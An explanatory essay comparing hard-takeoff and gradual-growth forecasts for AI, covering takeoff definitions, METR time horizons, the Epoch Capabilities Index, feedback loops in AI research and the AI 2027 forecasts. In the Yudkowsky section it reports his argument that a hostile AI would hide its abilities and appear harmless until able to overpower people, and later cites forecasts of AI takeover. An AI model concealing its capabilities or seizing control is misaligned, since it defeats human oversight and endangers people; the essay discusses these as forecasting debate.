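# Hard takeoff or gradual growth in AI: what a twofold to fivefold gain in ten years would mean

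## What hard takeoff, gradual growth and a 2x to 5x gain mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from systems that roughly match human ability to systems far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long that transition would last, and some doubt it will happen at all. A hard takeoff would take days, months or at most a couple of years. Under gradual growth, AI also keeps improving, possibly fast, but each year's gain resembles the last and society has years to respond. In one version of gradual growth, economy-wide productivity (output per hour of human work) rises to between two and five times its starting level over ten years.

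A hard takeoff is a forecast about what AI systems can do, while a twofold to fivefold gain is about what people produce with them. Someone could accept both forecasts or neither, and comparing them requires careful definitions.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British statistician imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a machine better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

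The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with two remarks that shorter retellings often leave out. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

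Good's argument supports the claim that a sufficiently able machine could design a better one, but it leaves open how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The whole series then fits within two years (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), which is a hard takeoff. If each redesign instead takes twice as long as the one before, the first four take 15 years and the fifth takes another 16. AI systems improve their successors in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first.

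In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their successors. This may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up because better AI is better at building AI.

### Hard and soft, fast and slow

Later writers added the speed, but in incompatible ways. Matthew Barnett collected their definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed.

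"Hard takeoff", or "foom", comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and describes a single system improving so quickly that the rest of the world can no longer control it. "Soft takeoff" has no settled definition and can simply mean the absence of a hard one. The economist Robin Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's picture. He objected to the idea that one project would outrun everybody else, but he argued that AI could make the economy double in a matter of months. Barnett points out that readers who describe Hanson's view as "slow", as some do, are therefore mistaken.

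In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time, from when a system is roughly at human level to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A hard takeoff of up to two years therefore covers all of Bostrom's fast range and the shorter part of his moderate range.

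The start and end of the period Bostrom measures are hard to identify in practice. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly moves, and then delivers centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback also requires automated physical industry, so it builds up more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics hold a third view, in which automated research makes science modestly faster or merely keeps it from stagnating.

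A "slow" takeoff in this literature can thus be very quick by ordinary standards, because the word often describes a curve without jumps, however steep. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski, in a discussion of a forecasting model by Tom Davidson, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Astral Codex Ten reports his forecast as about three years for takeoff, then less than one more year to significantly superhuman AI. Progress in the model is smooth throughout, but its last stage would probably still count as a hard takeoff by the definition above, because it takes AI from human level to well past it in under two years.

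The word "slow" can also mislead. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may arrive sooner than an abrupt one.

### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

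Two invented paths, both starting with world output at 100, show how the test works. If output reaches 200 after four years and 400 a year later, the takeoff was slow. If it grows 3% a year to about 113 after four years and then doubles to 225 in the fifth, the takeoff was fast. Even the slow path requires growth of 18.9% a year for four years, which is faster than any worldwide growth a living person has seen.

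A fast takeoff in this sense may have happened before. Daniel Kokotajlo, working for the research group AI Impacts, checked estimates of gross world product to see whether each doubling had followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier period of 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Estimates for those millennia are sparse, so the exceptions deserve only modest weight, but they suggest that economic growth can speed up sharply without the intermediate step that Christiano expects.

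The test can also detect a takeoff only if it shows up in the economy. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky says he expects growth to stay around 5% a year until a superhuman system abruptly ends human life, so statisticians would have no period of explosive growth to record. He accepts that his view counts as a fast takeoff if "output" includes a superhuman system's later expansion, but he thinks this wording misdescribes what he believes. Output figures may therefore confirm a slow takeoff while it is under way, but they give little warning of a fast one. Even Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

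Barnett also notes that world output might never double in a single year, a possibility that matters for a 2x to 5x gain. He calls this "no takeoff", and suggests annual growth of about 30% as the threshold that such a world would never exceed.

### Capability, research speed and productivity

These definitions measure at least three different things, and a multiple such as "5x" means something different for each.

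The first quantity is tested capability, or what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anybody uses it for that purpose. Bostrom's definition concerns capability. The second is the speed of AI research, on which Good's argument depends. Forecasters often express it as an acceleration factor, which is the present rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. The third is productivity, or output per hour of human work. A productivity figure needs a stated scope, such as a task, a firm or a country, because a fivefold gain on one task may add little to a firm's output if the task takes up little of the working day, and even less to a country's.

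Suppose a research engineer uses an AI system that gets stuck ten times a week, and each problem takes 20 minutes to fix. A newer system handles much longer tasks and gets stuck only five times a week, but its mistakes lie deeper in the work and take 45 minutes each to fix. The engineer now spends 225 minutes a week on repairs, up from 200. The engineer may still get more done overall, because the newer system finishes larger pieces of work, but the test score alone isn't enough to work out how much more.

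The figures in the example are invented, but METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, raises the same problem about its own measurements. One of the researchers behind those measurements warns in a note (METR, 2026) that a system able to do tasks twice as long does not double the degree of automation, because each remaining failure may need more human labour. Working out the effect on research speed would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the job by hand. Some tasks are also not worth handing over unless the system's success rate is 98% or more.

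### What the time horizon and the ECI measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

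log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here α stands for the system's ability and β for how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon equals 2 to the power α/β. Each time α rises by β, the horizon doubles. So if ability, as the equation defines it, rises at a steady rate, the horizon grows exponentially.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon are how long a task takes a human professional, not, as readers often assume, how long an AI system can work unattended. The system is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that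 took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The measurements have other limits. METR estimates a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people timed on them started with little background. An eight-hour horizon on this test is therefore closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

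Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

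The second common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Combining tests lets Epoch compare models released years apart, even after the newer ones have reached the maximum score on older tests. The combined score has no natural unit, so Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, and 150 to GPT-5.

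The ratio of two ECI scores is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, a ratio of 1.15. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the ratio would be 1.67, even though the models would be the same. Similarly, 20°C is 10 degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot.

Differences between scores don't depend on where the zero is set. The gap between the two models is 20 points on either version of the scale, and Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive wherever it occurs, at least in theory. Ratios between rates of change don't depend on the zero either. If the best score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, progress on this index has doubled in speed. An acceleration factor based on the ECI is therefore legitimate, although a "2x gain in ECI" is not.

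When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the 20-point gap between the two models amounts to four doublings, or a horizon sixteen times as long. A reader could describe the same improvement as 15%, 20 points or sixteenfold, but only the last two are informative.

### What 2x to 5x means in yearly growth

The tenth root of a ten-year multiple gives the yearly growth factor. The tenth root of 2 is 1.072 and the tenth root of 5 is 1.175, so a twofold to fivefold gain in ten years means growth of 7.2% to 17.5% a year. Ordinary productivity growth of 2% a year gives 1.22x over the same period. The table compares these rates with Christiano's four-year doubling and with a shorter period that becomes important below.

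| Path | Total gain | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, ten years | 1.22x | 2% | 35 years |
| Lower end of the range, ten years | 2x | 7.2% | 10 years |
| Upper end of the range, ten years | 5x | 17.5% | 4.3 years |
| Four-year doubling, kept up for ten years | 5.7x | 18.9% | 4 years |
| 2x between the end of 2026 and the end of 2032 | 2x | 12.2% | 6 years |
| 5x between the end of 2026 and the end of 2032 | 5x | 30.8% | 2.6 years |

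The upper end of the range is close to Christiano's slow takeoff. At 17.5% a year, output grows by 90% in four years and doubles in about four years and four months. The lower end is too slow even for the eight-year doubling he expects before a two-year one. A steady 2x to 5x path never reaches a one-year doubling. If growth continued at these rates, Barnett would call it "no takeoff", even if it felt dramatic to the people living through it.

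The comparison assumes that people keep working the same number of hours, because Christiano counts total output, whereas productivity is output per hour. If productivity rose fivefold while hours worked fell by half, total output would rise only 2.5 times, or 9.6% a year. In economies that hand over much of their work to machines, output and productivity could grow at very different rates.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 2x gain takes four months and a 5x gain takes a little over nine. Over ten years, the horizon would double thirty times, growing by a factor of about a billion. Four months is a reasonable assumption because METR reported a rise of about sixfold over the nine months to January 2026, which means a doubling every three and a half months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a slower pace for the period since 2019, with a doubling every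 seven months. At that pace, the horizon would still grow by a factor of about 145,000 in ten years.

The billionfold figure should not be read as a forecast. Applied to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, it would imply tasks that take about 2.6 million working years, and METR already describes speculation about horizons of months or years as fraught. Projects lasting months or years usually involve working with other people, which METR's tasks do not include. The calculation does show that a 2x to 5x gain over ten years makes sense as a forecast of productivity but not of capability as measured by time horizon, because a horizon that only doubled in ten years would mean that progress had almost stopped.

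A ten-year period ending in the early 2030s, say in 2032 or 2033, began in 2022 or 2023. With steady growth from the end of 2022, productivity at the end of 2026 would be 1.3 times its starting level in the 2x case and 1.9 times in the 5x case. If it had instead grown at an ordinary 2% a year, it would be 1.08 times its starting level, and would then have to grow 11% a year for the remaining six years to reach 2x, or 29% a year to reach 5x.

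If a forecaster starts counting at the end of 2026, the ten years run to the end of 2036. At the original rates of 7.2% and 17.5% a year, productivity would reach between 1.5 and 2.6 times its present level by the end of 2032. Reaching 2x by then would require growth of 12% a year, and reaching 5x would require 31%. If working hours stay steady, 31% is just above the 30% a year that Barnett suggests as the mark of a takeoff. So "5x by the early 2030s" can describe either a world that has entered a takeoff or one that has not, depending on when the forecaster starts counting.

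## The case for a hard takeoff

People who expect a hard takeoff would take a fivefold gain in productivity by the early 2030s as a sign that something had held AI back. Yudkowsky's early version of the case rests on what intelligence can do. Later writers have worked out how AI research would speed up, how long each step would take and, in some cases, the year the takeoff would happen.

### Small gains in ability, large gains in results

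Yudkowsky's best-known example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of his argument, the number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and about fourfold again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and eventually nuclear weapons. If AI develops the same way, companies could enlarge their systems repeatedly with modest results, until one more enlargement of the same size produces a system that outclasses people at nearly everything.

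He also doubts that size matters most. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, and they didn't do it by quadrupling the wingspan of a failed one. On this view, the first AI to transform the world will come from a discovery about how to make machines think, and no version nearly as good will have existed the year before.

Christiano replies that chimpanzees gained little from being better at science or toolmaking, so evolution never developed those abilities in them, even if small changes would have been enough. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful and would quickly adopt any small change that made a product ten times better, so large gains should rarely go unused. Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting each other, not for nuclear engineering, yet their brains turned out to be general enough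 for that too. He grants that deliberate work on generality should change the shape of the curve, but he sees no reason to expect a slightly less general system to deliver most of the benefit.

The example shows that a modest change in brains can have enormous results. But it is a single case, and nothing was selecting for those results. Astral Codex Ten's author was persuaded that it deserves little weight.

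Yudkowsky has two further reasons for expecting little economic warning, and both would apply even if ability rose smoothly. The first is that regulation delays the economic effects of AI. A system that can drive a car needs government approval before it affects the economy, which can take years, but a system able to overpower humanity could act without approval. The second is that a hostile system would have reason to hide its ability. If that ability doubles every six months and the system needs four times its present ability to defeat people, its best plan would be to appear harmless for a year. Economic growth during that year might even be lower than expected, because the system would hide what it could do.

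Yudkowsky puts more weight on recursive self-improvement than on analogies. In a partly imagined argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he objected to the idea that computer chips would keep improving at their usual pace after superintelligence arrived. Minds that ran a million times faster than human ones would have as much thinking time in 21 hours as people had between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing, so he thought it would be odd if they still needed a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. The historical pace depends on how much thought people can put into the problem, and self-improving AI would increase that amount. Astral Codex Ten adds that at such speeds, inputs other than thought would set the pace.

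Christiano agrees that AI able to develop better AI leads to runaway growth. He disputes that the change would be abrupt, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it.

### Three feedback loops

A hard takeoff therefore doesn't require a sudden jump if growth is fast enough. The research organisation Forethought, where Davidson now works, examines how fast growth might be in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which describes three feedback loops.

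In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data, the way a finished model uses computing power, and everything else about AI except the chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the manufacturing equipment. A better design has no effect until factories have adapted to it and produced a stock of new chips, which takes many months.

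The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots would mine the materials, build the factories and run them. This loop has the longest delay, because a new factory takes years to build.

Software work would probably be automated first because it takes place entirely on computers, inside the companies that want to automate it. These companies can study their own researchers' work and generate the training data, and they have a reason to start there because results would come quickly. Chip design is harder to automate because much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices, and because testing a new process requires physical experiments. Chip production involves many kinds of physical work, and robotics has progressed slowly.

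The loops add to one another, so progress might accelerate even if software alone is not enough. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology and 90% with all three, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict. But the later loops are slower, so a sudden takeoff would most likely have to come from software. Forethought also considers a gradual scenario plausible, in which progress continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 after AI takes over the work, and becomes extremely fast only once chip production has had time to expand.

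How far the software loop could go depends on physical limits. Forethought measures this in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it, and estimates that better software could raise it about a trillionfold, with large uncertainty. A trillionfold gain is 40 doublings. Effective compute in training has recently doubled about every three months, and at that pace 40 doublings would take ten years. They would take about six weeks at the theoretical maximum pace, which Forethought puts at about one doubling a day.

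### Three years of progress in one, or ten

Davidson's March 2025 estimate lies between these two rates. He thought the software loop would most likely compress about three years of AI progress into one, and might compress ten. The estimate assumes that AI can already do all the work of AI researchers. It also depends on how much the first such systems speed up research, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far away the physical limits are.

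If effective compute doubles every three months, three years of progress amounts to 12 doublings, or a gain of about 4,000 times. By Forethought's conversion, that is little more than one advance the size of the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. It is debatable whether one such advance would take AI from human level to far beyond it, so Davidson's most likely outcome is a borderline hard takeoff. Ten years of progress in one year would clearly be a hard takeoff, but it would also use up the entire trillionfold gain that Forethought thinks software might offer.

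The philosopher William MacAskill, also at Forethought, argues more broadly that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. That would take more than fast software, because new medicines need trials and new materials need factories.

How long each cycle of the loop takes also matters. If every new model takes three months to train, the loop can run at most four times a year, however good the researchers are. Daniel Eth and Davidson reply, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the cycles could become shorter as progress continues. The philosopher Toby Ord is more cautious. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent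 economic models suggest, and that the length of each cycle strongly affects how growth unfolds. Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date.

### Automating AI research

These estimates all assume that AI can do the research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 that this is realistic because AI research can be checked the way mathematics can. A computer can verify a formal proof or measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with less compute. AI systems can therefore make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed.

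The work also divides into manageable pieces. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that many of a researcher's tasks would take a person only a few hours. He compares them with METR's time horizon, which rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. The comparison is fair because both figures refer to human working time, but it does not cover the work of choosing the tasks and noticing when a result is misleading.

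*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent case for a hard takeoff. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind current AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark and Davidson. They claim that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They say preliminary evidence suggests that this could trigger an intelligence explosion.

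Part of their argument is that AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that leading AI companies employ. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. On a test of AI research tasks, AI systems produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the authors say this could be about ten times too high or too low.

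The calculation assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than current ones. If it needed a thousand times as many tokens for a day's work, the total would fall to the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, which is still more than the companies employ today. But a larger workforce would not speed up research in proportion, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and some work has to happen in sequence.

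The paper then estimates how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if returns to research stayed near the middle of existing estimates. Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

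Nine doublings at the present pace would take 40 months, so the first 17 months would contain a little over three years of progress. This broadly matches Davidson's estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because he is a co-author and both calculations rest on similar assumptions about returns to research. Most of the speed-up would come late. The third doubling would already take less than three months, and the ninth about two weeks. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, so the calculation works only if training becomes much shorter or companies can improve existing models without retraining them. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

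They also acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would hold back experiments, and that nobody has data on which research tasks will prove hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They think the productivity gains from automation are still too small for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. They add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

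The authors claim that a route to an intelligence explosion exists and fits the present evidence. They do not say that an explosion is more likely than not. The only date they give is also tentative. Some extrapolations of METR's time horizon suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects that last months.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a more specific scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. AI takes over much of the company's coding in early 2026, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government reorganises its AI industry to catch up. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

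The title did not represent a shared forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms human coders was 2030. They wanted the story to be as plausible as its detail allowed, and accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

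Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast in 2021, in a blog post about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast almost entirely right but lists some misses. American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, more than a year earlier than he expected, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has an interest in praising the forecast because he also helped write *AI 2027*.

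Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have since graded it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. The table gives their verdicts on some of the less technical predictions.

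| What the scenario described | The authors' verdict in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | Very close |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026 | No sign of this yet |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Roughly right: four months on the ECI, which may understate the gap |
| The leading company is secure against criminal hacking groups and insiders | Probably not met, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against AI agents |
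| AI becomes a more prominent public concern | The largest error, on a survey that the authors now think was a poor measure |

The figures for pace depend heavily on the method. In February, the authors' preferred averages ranged from 58% to 66%, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. In August they also dropped some older predictions from the calculation. Even the lower figures are compatible with a hard takeoff. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

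### The authors' later forecasts

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project also publish regular forecasts. One milestone they forecast is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

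The forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relies most on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that the extra speed, or uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

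The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in an April 2026 survey, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study measured only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With the other assumptions unchanged, an uplift of 4x would bring the milestone forward to autumn 2027, while 1.04x would delay it until spring 2030. In August, Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

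The forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At this more demanding milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

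His median therefore moved by at least a year in three months, mostly because of one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A forecast this sensitive to new evidence is a weak basis for naming a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the change is in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

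Christiano's views have shifted too. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. By November, according to Mowshowitz, he expected very rapid progress soon and thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. That timeline would leave much less time to respond than people usually associate with gradual growth.

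### What would count against a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky's version is the hardest to test because ordinary growth figures are not evidence against it. He doubts that partial ability brings a large part of the benefit, so a long period in which imperfect AI systems transformed the economy would be evidence against his view. One example would be Christiano's four-year doubling, completed before any system had moved far beyond human level.

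Researchers could test the feedback loops sooner. The calculation by Chan and colleagues fails if doubling the research effort less than doubles software efficiency. The limited data available also suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as leading models grow. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a company that had automated nearly all of its research without its algorithms improving any faster. Outsiders might not find out, because companies hold most of the relevant data. The authors want governments to consider requiring companies to report it.

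Coding uplift could provide an earlier sign. Halstead suggests that this uplift might grow more slowly if AI systems become more skilled without becoming more reliable or better aligned with what people want. Engineers would then still have to spend time checking the AI's work.

The dated forecasts will be easier to judge. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that will count against the AI Futures Project's latest update. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments do, the dates could pass without anyone learning whether the forecasters were right.

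The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that there is already evidence against these forecasts. He uses OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside the company with an 80% success rate. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because they favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. If he is right, AI's progress on the checkable parts of AI research may be a poor guide to its progress on the rest.

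His comparison covers only a few months and uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The METR estimate that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts was about Anthropic, so part of the disagreement may come from looking at different companies.

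## The case for gradual growth

Naam doubts that a hard takeoff is coming, but he expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has. Others doubt it for different reasons. Robin Hanson thinks that AI's skill in mathematics and coding will not carry over to most other work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that firms and governments will take decades to make full use of AI, however capable it becomes in the laboratory. A person could hold any of these positions without the others, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

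### Fast progress without a break

The argument for gradual growth comes mainly from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. By the time the most powerful system arrives, its predecessors will already have changed the economy.

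Christiano expects AI that can make world output grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive years before AI that can double it in a year. This forecast isn't reassuring, because at 50% a year output more than doubles in two years.

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern. Too little uranium produces no nuclear explosion at all, so a bomb just below the threshold is almost useless. Anyone who expects a hard takeoff needs a reason to think AI has a similar threshold. In 2018, Christiano found none of the proposed reasons convincing.

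He later suggested revenue as an early check. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, they might be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when it begins, a range of six tenfold steps. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin in each step, reaching $1 billion a year without a takeoff rules out the first two, and reaching $100 billion rules out the first four. Someone who started with one chance in three of a fast takeoff would lower that to one in four at $1 billion and one in seven at $100 billion.

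One objection is that people who expect takeoff to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet have predicted nothing about the revenue of present systems. Christiano answers that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that earlier systems will not transform the world first. That seems right, but $100 billion is only about a thousandth of world output, so the revenue test falls far short of showing such a transformation.

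Timing is a bigger problem for Christiano's economic prediction. If world output doubled within 2030, a slow takeoff would require an earlier doubling between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029, or growth of 18.9% a year. Nothing like that growth has begun. A takeoff that soon would count as fast by his test, even if each AI system was only slightly better than the one before, because the economy would not have had time to reflect the gradual improvement.

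### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) divides AI self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI works with increasing autonomy, but further improvements become harder to find. In Type 5, improvements become easier to find, and progress keeps accelerating towards superintelligence.

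He thinks AI companies have made real progress on Types 1 and 2, since powerful models already help train smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence of Type 3, although the Chinese company Alibaba has made strong claims. He thinks fully autonomous self-improvement will probably arrive at some point, but that it won't lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough. He calculates that the present feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

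Naam also thinks that narrow superintelligence already exists in fields where a computer can generate unlimited practice material and check nearly every answer without waiting for people or the physical world. Chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming meet these conditions, but most work does not. Current models also need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience.

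Naam's main evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. He reports that OpenAI's models completed 86% of the shortest tasks, which would take a person less than 15 minutes, without human help. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models completed tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark, he estimates about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, which is 16 times the figure from OpenAI's records. *AI 2027* implied about 11 hours by July 2026, or 44 times that figure.

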